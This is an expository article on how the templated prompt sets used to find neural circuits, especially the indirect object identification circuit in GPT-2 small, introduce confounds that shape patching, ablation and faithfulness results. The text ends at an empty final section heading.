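# Dataset confounds in the templated prompts used to discover neural circuits

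## What is a circuit, and why is it looked for with templated prompts?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Researchers often take one narrow task that a language model can do, such as adding two numbers or picking the right name to end a sentence, and look for the parts of the model that do it. A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers believe performs the task.

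To find a circuit, researchers usually run the model on hundreds of sentences made from a few *templates*. A template is a sentence frame with slots that a program fills with names, places or objects (the *fillers*). Together, these sentences form the *prompt set*. Sentences made this way share more than the task. For instance, they may all join two names with "and" or draw on the same short list of nouns. Such a regularity is a *confound* if it is not part of the task but still affects which circuit researchers find or how people interpret it.

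In the best-known case, GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with roughly 120 million parameters, has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *MIB*, their benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) still count this among the most studied tasks in the field.

### The model as a graph

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary on how likely it is to come next. These scores are called *logits*, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each token position separately.

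At every token position the model keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. At first it encodes only the token and its position in the text. Each head and each MLP then reads from it and adds its output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, where whatever one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it.

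Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one token position to another. They do this in two separable steps. A head first sets how much weight to give each earlier position (how much to "attend" to it) by comparing a *query* computed at the current position with a *key* computed at each earlier one. It then copies some of the information (the *value*) stored at the positions with the most weight. A head can therefore be very good at copying names and still copy the wrong one, if its query leads it to give the most weight to the wrong position.

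Since the residual stream is a running sum, each component receives the outputs of all the components before it. These connections form a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge from every node to every later one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). There are so many because each head has separate inputs for its query, key and value. A circuit is a small piece of this graph. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that contain 1 to 2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of the model's performance.

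### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

The basic experiment is *patching*. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the output (the *activation*) of every component, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If this raises the score of "Paris" relative to "Rome", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. The experimenter repeats this for every component of interest. Anything the two prompts share, such as being in English or stating a location, stays the same in both runs and does not show up in the result.

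Altered prompts that supply replacement values are *reference prompts*, which many papers call corrupted or counterfactual prompts. Putting an original activation into the run on a reference prompt tests whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour, while the reverse swap tests whether the behaviour needs the component. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two tests can give different results when two components do the same job, because disrupting one changes nothing if the other still works.

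*Ablation* switches a component off by replacing its output with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on a reference prompt.

Each of these experiments needs a measure of the model's performance. The usual one is the *logit difference*, which is the score, or logit, for the right answer minus the logit for the wrong one. If "Mary" has a logit of 15 and "John" a logit of 12, the difference is 3, which makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend this measure over probability, partly because probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely.

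*Faithfulness* then measures how much of the full model's behaviour remains when the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit. Mueller and colleagues use this formula, and so do Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

Here m is the average logit difference over the prompt set, G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. If m is 3.5 for the full model, 2.9 for the circuit, and 0.5 for the empty circuit, faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. The score can exceed 1, for example when the circuit leaves out components that lower the right answer's logit.

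Testing more than 30,000 edges one at a time is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced one method, *edge attribution patching* (EAP), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. EAP takes the change in an edge's activation between the original prompt and its reference prompt and multiplies it by the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit difference responds to small changes at that point. Two forward runs of the model and one backward run give a score for every edge on a prompt pair. Researchers then rank the edges by the size of their average score over all the pairs and keep the top ones.

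The estimate is rough. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and actual patching effects (R² = 0.27), although across three tasks the method recovered known circuits better overall than the slower search it was compared with. One source of error is that the gradient can be close to zero at the original prompt even when the edge matters. Hanna and colleagues therefore proposed EAP-IG (IG stands for "integrated gradients"), which averages the gradient over several steps, five in their case, between the reference prompt and the original.

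Rai and colleagues stress that averaging over prompts treats every prompt as an instance of the same computation. The procedure returns one circuit for the whole prompt set without checking whether the prompts share a computation.

### The indirect object circuit

Most later work refers back to the circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied a task they called indirect object identification (IOI). In the example about Mary and John, "Mary" is the indirect object (IO) and "John" is the subject, whose first and second mentions are labeled S1 and S2. The researchers chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and because a simple procedure solves it. The procedure is to find all the names so far (Mary, John, John), drop any name that occurs twice, and output the name that remains.

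Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output using *path patching*, which changes only what one head passes to a chosen later component. The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

| Class of head | Number | Active at | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | S2 | attend to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before |
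| Previous-token | 2 | the token after S1 | copy information about S1 onto that token |
| Induction | 4 | S2 | attend to the token after S1 and give a similar signal of repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | last token | reduce the name movers' attention to S1 and S2 |
| Name mover | 3 | last token | copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | last token | lower the score of the name they attend to |
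| Backup name mover | 8 | last token | mostly copy names, once the name movers are off |

In the example, the computation starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write into the residual stream that the name is a repeat. Induction heads detect the same repetition less directly. Elhage and colleagues had described these heads as a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences. After A, B and a second A, such a head raises the score of B. In the IOI circuit, they mainly signal the repetition and the position of the first "John".

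Next, at the last token, "to", S-inhibition heads copy the signal from the second "John". This signal has one part for the position of the repeated name and one for the name itself. The S-inhibition heads use it to change the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John". That leaves "Mary" with most of the attention, and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output.

The evidence for the name movers is fairly direct. Their attention to the indirect object averaged 0.59. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching the four S-inhibition heads moved the name movers' attention back towards S1, as expected from the S-inhibition heads' proposed role.

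Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the indirect object a higher score than the subject 99.3% of the time. The 99.3% compares only those two names. The average probability of the right name was 49%, so about half of the model's probability went to other continuations. Ablating every head outside the circuit reduced the logit difference by 0.46, so Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. They divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's, which gives the same result as the formula above when the empty circuit scores zero. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the 87% changes considerably with the method of ablation, so it is best treated as a historical figure.

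Wang and colleagues also reported limitations of their account. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so faithfulness alone could not show that the larger circuit was the better explanation. Removing all three name movers from the model reduced performance by only 5%, which led the researchers to discover the backup heads. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the model differently. The largest gap they found was 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The circuit also includes only attention heads. The MLPs stayed on throughout, and the model could no longer do the task when the researchers switched off all the MLPs after the first layer.

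### The sentences behind it

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates. One of them is "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", where the model has to supply the final [A]. Each template comes in two name orders. In the BABA order the subject stands first, as here, and in the ABBA order the indirect object does. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every filler is exactly one token long. The names and orders alone allow 297,000 different sentences, all of them built on the same 15 frames. (The famous sentence about Mary, John and the store does not quite match any of the 15. The nearest one begins with "After".)

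The reference prompts for ablation come from the same templates but use three unrelated names, so no name repeats. Miller and colleagues give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This prompt has no right answer and does not need one, because it only supplies activations.

Researchers use templates, even though ordinary text is free and plentiful, partly because templates come with known answers. Computing a logit difference requires a right token and a wrong token for every prompt. In this template, the name in [A] is always the right token and the name in [B] is always the wrong one, so nobody has to label the prompts, and a program can write 100,000 of them as easily as ten.

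Templates also keep token positions aligned. The IOI circuit is made of heads at particular positions, and a duplicate-token head belongs to it only at S2. Ablating a head with its average output at a position requires the word there to play the same role in every prompt averaged. A two-token name would shift the rest of the sentence by one position, so the average for the verb would mix verbs with names. Wang and colleagues therefore used one-token fillers. They also averaged separately for each template, since the same position can hold different kinds of word. For example, the fifth token is a verb in templates that begin "After [B] and [A] went" and a name in those that begin "Then, [B] and [A]".

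The need for *matched pairs* is perhaps the hardest to meet without templates. Patching compares two runs, so the original and reference prompts should have the same length and differ only in what the experimenter wants to trace. With a template, this takes a single substitution. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", so that nothing in the prompt favors either of the two earlier names. Zhang and Nanda change it to the indirect object's name, which reverses the correct answer. The matched partner of a newspaper sentence is much less clear. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider constructing such pairs the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a standard set of tasks.

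Another reason so much of this work has stayed with one task is that GPT-2 small can do few others well, and a circuit for something the model cannot do would not explain much. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, the model completed 92% of the indirect object prompts correctly, but answered only 6% of a set of simple multiple-choice questions correctly and no more than 10% of additions or subtractions.

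Researchers have good reasons to use templates, and most of the experiments above would be difficult without them, but templates limit what the results cover. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching always relies on a particular distribution of prompts and supports no claims about the model's behaviour outside it. Rai and colleagues note that circuit research has no formal definition of a task and in practice uses the dataset as one. By that standard, Wang and colleagues found the circuit for their 15 frames, but this doesn't establish that it is also the circuit for identifying indirect objects.

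All 15 frames join the two names with "and" and have "to" as the last word before the answer. In 13 of them the subject gives something to the other person, and in the other two the subject says something. Exactly one name repeats, and it is always the subject of the final clause. The recipe that the circuit supposedly carries out depends on the repetition, not on subjects, objects or giving, so it would work just as well on a bare list of names in which one name appeared twice. The question is which of these shared features the circuit actually depends on, since some may make no difference to it.

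## How does a regularity in the prompts get into the circuit?

The 15 frames of the indirect object prompts have many features in common, and GPT-2 small may use any of them. Which features end up in the circuit depends on which ones the model uses, but also on the reference prompts, how closely each feature correlates with the right answer, and how the researchers average over prompts. The same feature can enter the circuit under one choice and drop out under another, with no change in the model.

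### What prompts and reference prompts share

Suppose that the output of an attention head has two parts:

h = n + c

The part n varies with the name in the prompt, and c is constant. For example, c might encode that the head has found a name, whichever name it is. Real outputs are long lists of numbers, but single numbers are enough here. Let c be 3 and n be +2 for half of the names and −2 for the other half, so that the head outputs either 5 or 1.

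If c is the same in the reference prompts, the head's average output over them is 3. Mean ablation then replaces the 5 or the 1 with 3, which removes the information about the name and leaves c in place. If another head outputs 3 on every prompt, ablating it replaces 3 with 3. That head seems to do nothing, so researchers leave it out of the circuit, even if a later head cannot work without that 3. The circuit still passes the faithfulness test because the ablation keeps supplying the 3. Using the output from a single reference prompt instead of the average gives the same result for this head. Zero ablation would reveal that dependence because it replaces the 3 with 0.

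Wang and colleagues describe this property of mean ablation themselves. It removes what varies across the reference prompts, such as the value of a name, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that a head is outputting a name. They chose their reference prompts accordingly. A name repeats in every IOI prompt, so the fact of a repetition is part of c. If they had averaged over the IOI prompts themselves, the ablated heads would have gone on signaling a repetition, which is useful for solving the task. In their three-name reference prompts, no name repeats. With n̄ for the average of the varying part over the reference prompts, and c_ref for the constant part there, mean ablation changes the head's output by

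(n̄ − n) + (c_ref − c)

The second bracket is zero for everything the prompts and reference prompts share. Repetition differs between them, so the bracket is nonzero and the heads that detect repetition have a measurable effect.

Wang and colleagues averaged within each template, so an ablated head still outputs its usual information about that template's grammar. They did this to preserve grammatical information unrelated to the task. This choice of reference prompts determined in advance that repetition would count as part of the task and the sentence frame would not. The choice is sensible for studying how the model picks one of two names, but it means that finding no head in the circuit that responds to the word "and" is not evidence that the model ignores "and".

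Heimersheim and Nanda use an IOI sentence in which John gave away some milk and the names appear in the order "John and Mary … John". They list several possible reference prompts for this sentence and what each one reveals.

| Names in the reference prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | the name and the position of the indirect object |
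| Mary and John … Mary | the name of the indirect object, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | specifics of the task, such as whether a name repeats at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | all the relevant components |

Even the last version, which replaces all the names, keeps "and", "gave" and "to". We can conclude that it finds all the relevant components only if we already assume that the frame is irrelevant.

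The logit difference also hides some constants. A component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally doesn't change the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda count this as an advantage, because it separates the choice between the names from whatever makes the model expect a name. But it also hides any regularity that makes every name more likely, even if the reference prompts vary it.

Zhang and Nanda show how much the choice of alteration can matter. On 500 IOI prompts, they either replaced the second mention of the subject with the indirect object's name or added random noise to the numbers that represent that token inside the model. They counted a head as detected if its patching effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they measured the effect by probability, replacing the name detected one of the three name movers and neither of the two duplicate-token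 heads, while adding noise detected one duplicate-token head and no name movers. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend replacing the name. But the altered prompt then still repeats a name, so patching can trace which name repeats but not the fact that one does.

Zero ablation removes constants too, which makes it a possible remedy, but researchers disagree about it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) cites the argument that zeros and averages both take the model too far from activations that could occur. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation was too aggressive in practice, and that circuits needed more components to maintain their performance. Some of those extra components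 may supply a constant that the task depends on and others may only keep later layers working, but the size of the circuit can't be used to distinguish them.

The choice of reference prompts may also matter less in some models than these examples suggest. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) examines how ESM-3, a model trained on proteins, recognizes repeated stretches of a protein sequence. The circuits found with several ways of altering the sequences shared a core of components and differed mainly in how many others they included.

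### Cues that always favor the right answer

A feature that varies between prompts does not cancel out in this way. If it always favors the right answer, the search counts its effect as part of the task.

Imagine a model that uses two cues to choose between the names. The task cue is that one name repeats, and it adds 2 to the logit difference in every prompt. The side cue is the order of the names, and the model favors the second one. This adds 1 when the correct name comes second, as in BABA prompts, and subtracts 1 when it comes first, as in ABBA prompts. Separate components carry the two cues, their effects add up, and the empty circuit scores 0.

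| | BABA prompts only (side cue aligned in 100%) | Half BABA, half ABBA (aligned in 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's logit difference | 3 | 3 or 1, average 2 |
| Average effect of the side cue | 1 | 0 |
| Average size of that effect, ignoring its sign | 1 | 1 |
| Logit difference of a circuit with only the task cue | 2 | 2 |
| Faithfulness of that circuit | 0.67 | 1 |

On BABA prompts alone, a circuit that uses only the task cue recovers two thirds of the model's performance. This is below the 85% that Hanna and colleagues require, so a search with that target adds the component for the side cue. The data don't distinguish this component from the rest, and the researchers will probably describe it as part of how the model identifies indirect objects.

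When both orders appear equally often, the side cue's average effect is zero. A method that ranks edges by the size of their average score therefore ranks the side cue's edges last, and a circuit with only the task cue gets a perfect score. But this circuit's logit difference is always 2, while the model's is either 3 or 1, so the circuit is off by 1 on every prompt. Balancing the prompts removes the side cue from the circuit, but the model still depends on it as much as before.

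If the side cue added or subtracted 3, the model would choose the wrong name in every ABBA prompt (2 − 3 = −1), while the circuit would choose the right name and still have a faithfulness of 1.

A much milder form of this mismatch occurs in GPT-2 small. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared Wang and colleagues' circuit with the full model prompt by prompt. Under mean ablation, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956. It chose the same name as the model in 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but in only 15.2% of those that the model got wrong. The model makes few mistakes on this task (225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts), so they hardly affect the average.

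Zhang and colleagues then restored 63 combinations of a head and a token position that the circuit had left out. In the test set, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. So components outside the circuit push the model towards particular wrong names. The experiment was not designed to test whether these components respond to regularities in the templates.

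To find out how much each of two coinciding cues contributes, researchers have to vary them independently. Wang and colleagues did this for the position part and the name part of the signal that S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. In ordinary IOI prompts, both parts steer the name movers away from the same name. The researchers made sets of prompts in which the position part was either original or inverted, and the name part was original, random or inverted. They then patched the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from these sets into runs on the original prompts. The resulting logit difference was close to

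2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

where P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or inverted name. The two weights happen to be close to the 2 and 1 of the invented example. On ordinary prompts both P and T equal 1, and only their combined effect is visible (3.30 by the formula, 3.55 as measured). When Wang and colleagues inverted the position alone, the measured value dropped to −0.99, so the model now preferred the subject's name.

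### Fillers that are not interchangeable

A template treats all the fillers of a slot as equivalent. The model is supposed to find the recipient in the same way whether the subject gives a ring or a drink. If it doesn't, averaging over the prompts can hide the difference. Suppose one object out of eight activates an extra component, which shifts the logit difference by 2. The average effect over all eight objects is 0.25, which may well be too small for the component to be included in the circuit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, suspect something like this in the IOI circuit, whose output differs most from the model's on prompts with romantic objects such as a kiss.

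The usual pairing of prompts makes such effects even harder to see. In the IOI data that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso started from, a prompt and its reference prompt have the same place and object and differ only in the names. Anything the object contributes is the same for both prompts, so the ablation supplies it, as it supplied the 3 above. The researchers instead combined each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 reference prompts, regardless of object or place. This test is harder because the ablated components carry information about the wrong object as well as the wrong names. A poor score on it does not necessarily mean that the circuit lacks part of the mechanism for choosing a name.

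With this method they also found a confound, an accidental filler word that leaked from a reference prompt into the output. The docstring task asks a small four-layer model to name the next parameter in the description of a Python function. Seven of the published circuit's ten worst cases used the same reference prompt. That prompt had a parameter called "file", and the circuit predicted "file" even though the word did not appear in the original prompt, so it could only have come from the ablated components.

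### Averages over different computations

Averaging can also combine computations that never occur together. Suppose edge A scores 0.5 on every prompt, edge B scores 1 on ABBA prompts and 0 on BABA prompts, and edge C does the reverse. In a balanced prompt set, all three average 0.5 and get the same rank. If all three are kept, the circuit contains A, B and C, although no prompt depends on both B and C. This merged circuit can still be faithful to each group of prompts, as Rai and colleagues found when they deliberately mixed two tasks. An edge that scores 1 on one prompt in twenty and 0 on the rest averages 0.05 and is probably left out.

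Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact patching effect of every edge of GPT-2 small on each IOI prompt separately. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean, as it would be if the effect were three times as large on one half of the prompts as on the other. An edge like B, which is fully on for half of the prompts and off for the rest, would have a standard deviation as large as its mean. So the exact effects vary a good deal, but usually less than in the invented example. The EAP estimates varied more, with standard deviations that often exceeded the mean, so some of the apparent differences between prompts are estimation errors.

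When scores vary this much, the rule for combining them matters. Méloux and colleagues also looked for circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a newer and larger model, on the task of completing a year so that it is later than one already mentioned. They used EAP-IG in two ways. One summed the scores over prompts and ablated with averages, while the other took the median score and ablated with activations from reference prompts. The resulting circuits had 28 and 10 edges, and shared only 3 of the 35 edges found in either circuit, an overlap of 0.086. Yet their predictions differed from the full model's about equally often, on 19% and 20% of the prompts, so the error rate alone would have given no reason to prefer one circuit over the other.

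In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) report more consistency than this. They extracted a separate circuit for each prompt, using 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks, including IOI, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each circuit consisted of the top 10% of whole heads and MLPs, rather than edges. With EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of the components in a prompt's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts for the same task. This is evidence against the idea that models process the prompts in a typical set with unrelated computations.

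This consistency is weaker evidence than it looks because the recurring components were not specific to their task. Ablating the circuit of a different task reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points. Much of the consistency may come from components that the models need for nearly every task, and the part that distinguishes one task from another could still vary between prompts.

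The same components can also perform the same function with different inputs. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a circuit for each IOI prompt in GPT-2 small and found that the circuits formed one cluster for ABBA prompts and another for BABA prompts. One of the name movers appears in both clusters but receives very different signals in each. A list of heads for the whole prompt set would include that name mover without showing this difference.

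### The ablation helps define the task

Miller and colleagues concluded more generally from their tests of faithfulness scores that the task a circuit has to do depends partly on the ablation. For example, if researchers testing the IOI circuit replace the outputs of all other heads with averages over three-name prompts, those heads carry almost no information about particular names, and the circuit has to choose between Mary and John without it. If the replacement values come from a single reference prompt about Gary, Nora and Naomi, the circuit has to make the same choice while the other heads supply information about those three names.

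Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the effect of such misleading values "spoofing". To reduce it, they replace a component's output with the constant that damages the model's predictions least, as measured by the loss. A constant carries no information about the individual prompt. But if researchers fit it to prompts in which a name always repeats, it can carry the information that a name repeats, which Wang and colleagues took care to remove.

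The choice of ablation has a large effect on the scores. Zhang and colleagues tested four IOI circuits for GPT-2 small with all three kinds. Wang and colleagues had found one of the circuits by hand. The other three came from EAP-IG, from the automated search of Conmy and colleagues (ACDC), which patches edges one at a time from the output backwards, and from Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep.

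| Circuit | Average over prompts | One reference prompt | Learned constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The same 26 heads score 0.956 under one ablation and 0.644 under another. Even the ranking of the circuits depends on the ablation. The Edge Pruning circuit is the furthest from the full model's score of 1 when the ablation uses averages, but the closest when it uses single reference prompts. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ablation was used, and differences between scores from different papers may reflect the ablations more than the circuits.

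Miller and colleagues found that the hand-made IOI circuit scored higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. The 87% score that Wang and colleagues originally reported covers both orders, so it partly reflects the mix of prompts. A researcher could raise the score by using more BABA prompts, without changing the circuit.

The way of averaging also changed the result in their tests. The usual formula averages the logit differences and then divides, while the alternative computes a ratio for each prompt and averages the ratios. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 2, the circuit's are 2 and 4, and the empty circuit scores 0. Averaging first gives 3 / 3 = 1, a perfect score. Averaging the separate ratios, 0.5 and 2, gives 1.25. Neither number shows that the circuit is off by 2 on both prompts, but the average absolute error or a plot of the individual prompts would.

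### The model, the circuit and the explanation

Three claims about a cue are easy to confuse, though any of them can be true without the others: the model uses the cue, the circuit includes the components that carry it, and the explanation of the circuit mentions it.

In the example with two cues, the model prefers the second name throughout. The circuit includes this preference when all the prompts are BABA prompts and omits it when the orders are balanced. In the first case, if someone labels the component as part of "identifying the indirect object", their explanation leaves out a cue that the circuit includes. A constant word like "and" could matter to the model and appear in neither the circuit nor the explanation. In the docstring task, the circuit's output followed the word "file", which the full model could not have used because it was not in the prompt. By contrast, GPT-2 small uses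 the repeated name in IOI, the circuit has heads that detect the repetition, and Wang and colleagues' recipe explicitly includes it.

Researchers can test whether the model uses a cue by changing the cue in the prompts and running the intact model. Finding out whether the circuit includes the cue takes a separate test, with reference prompts in which the cue differs. To test the explanation, researchers need to check its predictions on prompts where the cue and the task point to different answers. If two prompt sets lead to different circuits, that is direct evidence only about what the circuits include. The model may use the same cues on both sets, and the circuits may differ because of the reference prompts or the averaging.

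## Does the circuit depend on word order and connecting words?

GPT-2 small relies heavily on where the repeated name first appeared in the sentence. Much of this positional information depends on the word "and", which joins the two names in all 15 indirect object templates. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of position in 2022 but could not say exactly how the model represented it. Two years later, other researchers identified the role of "and" by replacing the word.

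### Avoiding a name and avoiding a place

The S-inhibition heads pass the name movers a signal with two parts. The *token signal* identifies which name to avoid regardless of its position, while the *position signal* identifies which position to avoid regardless of the name there.

To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues altered the prompts in three ways, alone or in combination. Replacing both names with random ones keeps the position signal but makes the token signal useless. Swapping the first two names keeps the subject but moves its first mention to the other place. Changing only the second mention from John to Mary makes Mary the subject and inverts both signals. This gave six prompt sets, including the original. They patched the S-inhibition outputs from each set into runs on the original prompts. For the prompt about Mary and John, the score is always the logit of "Mary"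 minus the logit of "John".

| Prompt that supplies the S-inhibition outputs | Position | Name | Measured score | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, John | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| When Alice and Bob …, Bob | original | random | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| When John and Mary …, Mary | original | inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| When John and Mary …, John | inverted | original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
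| When Bob and Alice …, Bob | inverted | random | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| When Mary and John …, Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The last column uses their formula, 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T (P for position, T for name). In the second row this gives 2.31 + 0 = 2.31, close to the measured 2.45. In the fourth row it gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, compared with a measured −0.99. Wang and colleagues report an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. The formula's predictions are too low in all six rows, so components outside these four heads probably also favor "Mary" a little.

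The position signal is clearly the stronger one. Inverting the name alone lowers the score by 1.78, compared with 4.54 for the position alone.

Wang and colleagues traced the position signal back to the duplicate-token and induction heads. When they patched these heads with outputs from prompts with an altered position, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. Patching in outputs from prompts with other names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads seem to carry information about where the repeated name appeared but hardly any about which name it was.

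### What could "position" mean?

In the sentence about Mary and John, changing the name order from ABBA to BABA changes several things at once.

| Possible meaning of "position" | ABBA (Mary and John … John) | BABA (John and Mary … John) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute position of S1 | fourth word | second word |
| Distance from S1 to S2 | 6 tokens | 8 tokens |
| Order of the names | repeated name comes second | repeated name comes first |
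| Place relative to "and" | after | before |

Any of these could serve as the position signal. Wang and colleagues expected the signal to be mostly the distance between S1 and S2, partly because earlier research had found attention heads that do similar arithmetic with positions. They tested this by patching in S-inhibition outputs from prompts with longer beginnings, which move all the names to later positions but leave the distance between S1 and S2 unchanged. Patching changed the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.57.

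This result rules out absolute position as the explanation. But lengthening the beginning also preserves the order of the names and their places around "and", so the test supports those two explanations as much as it supports distance. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that they did not have a complete answer and called the question one of the most interesting directions for further work.

Their search for the circuit could not have answered it either, because the three-name reference prompts contain "and" too.

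The ambiguity persists in later work. Mueller and colleagues include the two signals in their benchmark and test every subset of the four S-inhibition heads to find which heads carry which signal. They define position as whether the subject is the first or the second name. Because every template contains "and", position defined this way can't be distinguished from whether the subject comes before or after "and".

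### Replacing "and"

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a different tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, to find the role of "and". This is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. These directions are called *features*, and ideally each responds to something people can recognize, such as a repeated word.

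Kissane and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention layer of GPT-2 small. In layer 5 (counting from 0), which contains induction heads, hundreds of features were active at S2 in at least one prompt. Switching these features off one at a time lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 for only three of them. Two of the three mattered most on BABA prompts, and the third on ABBA prompts.

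To interpret the three features, the researchers looked at ordinary texts that activated them strongly. All three responded to repeated words. The BABA features seemed to respond when the earlier mention came before "and", and the ABBA feature when it came after. The researchers therefore hypothesized that the position signal depends only on which side of "and" the repeated name stood.

Reading features this way takes some guesswork, so Kissane and colleagues tested the hypothesis without autoencoders. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2 with outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had new random names, extra text at the beginning (such as "It was a nice day") and extra text between S1 and S2, the model kept 93% of the logit difference, even though the token signal, the absolute positions and the distance had all changed. When the only change was "alongside"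 instead of "and", the model kept 43%.

Both percentages measure how much of these two layers' contribution at S2 survives, not how much of the total logit difference does. The unaltered model scores 100%, and the model with both layers' outputs at S2 set to zero scores 0%.

The two experiments are more convincing together than separately. The 93% result rules out distance as the main content of the signal, but the altered prompts in that experiment still had the names in the same order and on the same sides of "and". The change to "alongside" keeps the order and the distance but removes more than half of the contribution. A signal that meant only "the repeated name came second" should have persisted after this change.

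The small effect of changing the names also agrees with the earlier finding that the induction heads pass on hardly any information about which name is repeated.

Induction heads may explain why "and" matters. They attend to the token after the first "John", which is always "and" in BABA prompts but a verb, such as "went" or "had", in ABBA prompts. So these heads can distinguish the two orders from this one token, without counting names or tokens.

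Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, independently reached a similar account by comparing one BABA prompt with its ABBA version. In the BABA prompt, the second "John" activates an induction feature that raises the logit of "and". "Mary" carries a feature for an entity that follows "and", and the last token attends to an entity of that kind. In the ABBA prompt, "Mary" comes before "and" and has no such feature. The model instead retrieves "Mary" through a feature that GPT-4 described as marking the likely main topic of the text. Ge and colleagues found the same attention heads in both circuits but completely different features. Their evidence is detailed but comes from only two sentences, and they note that the analysis might not generalize to other inputs.

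### How far the "and" result goes

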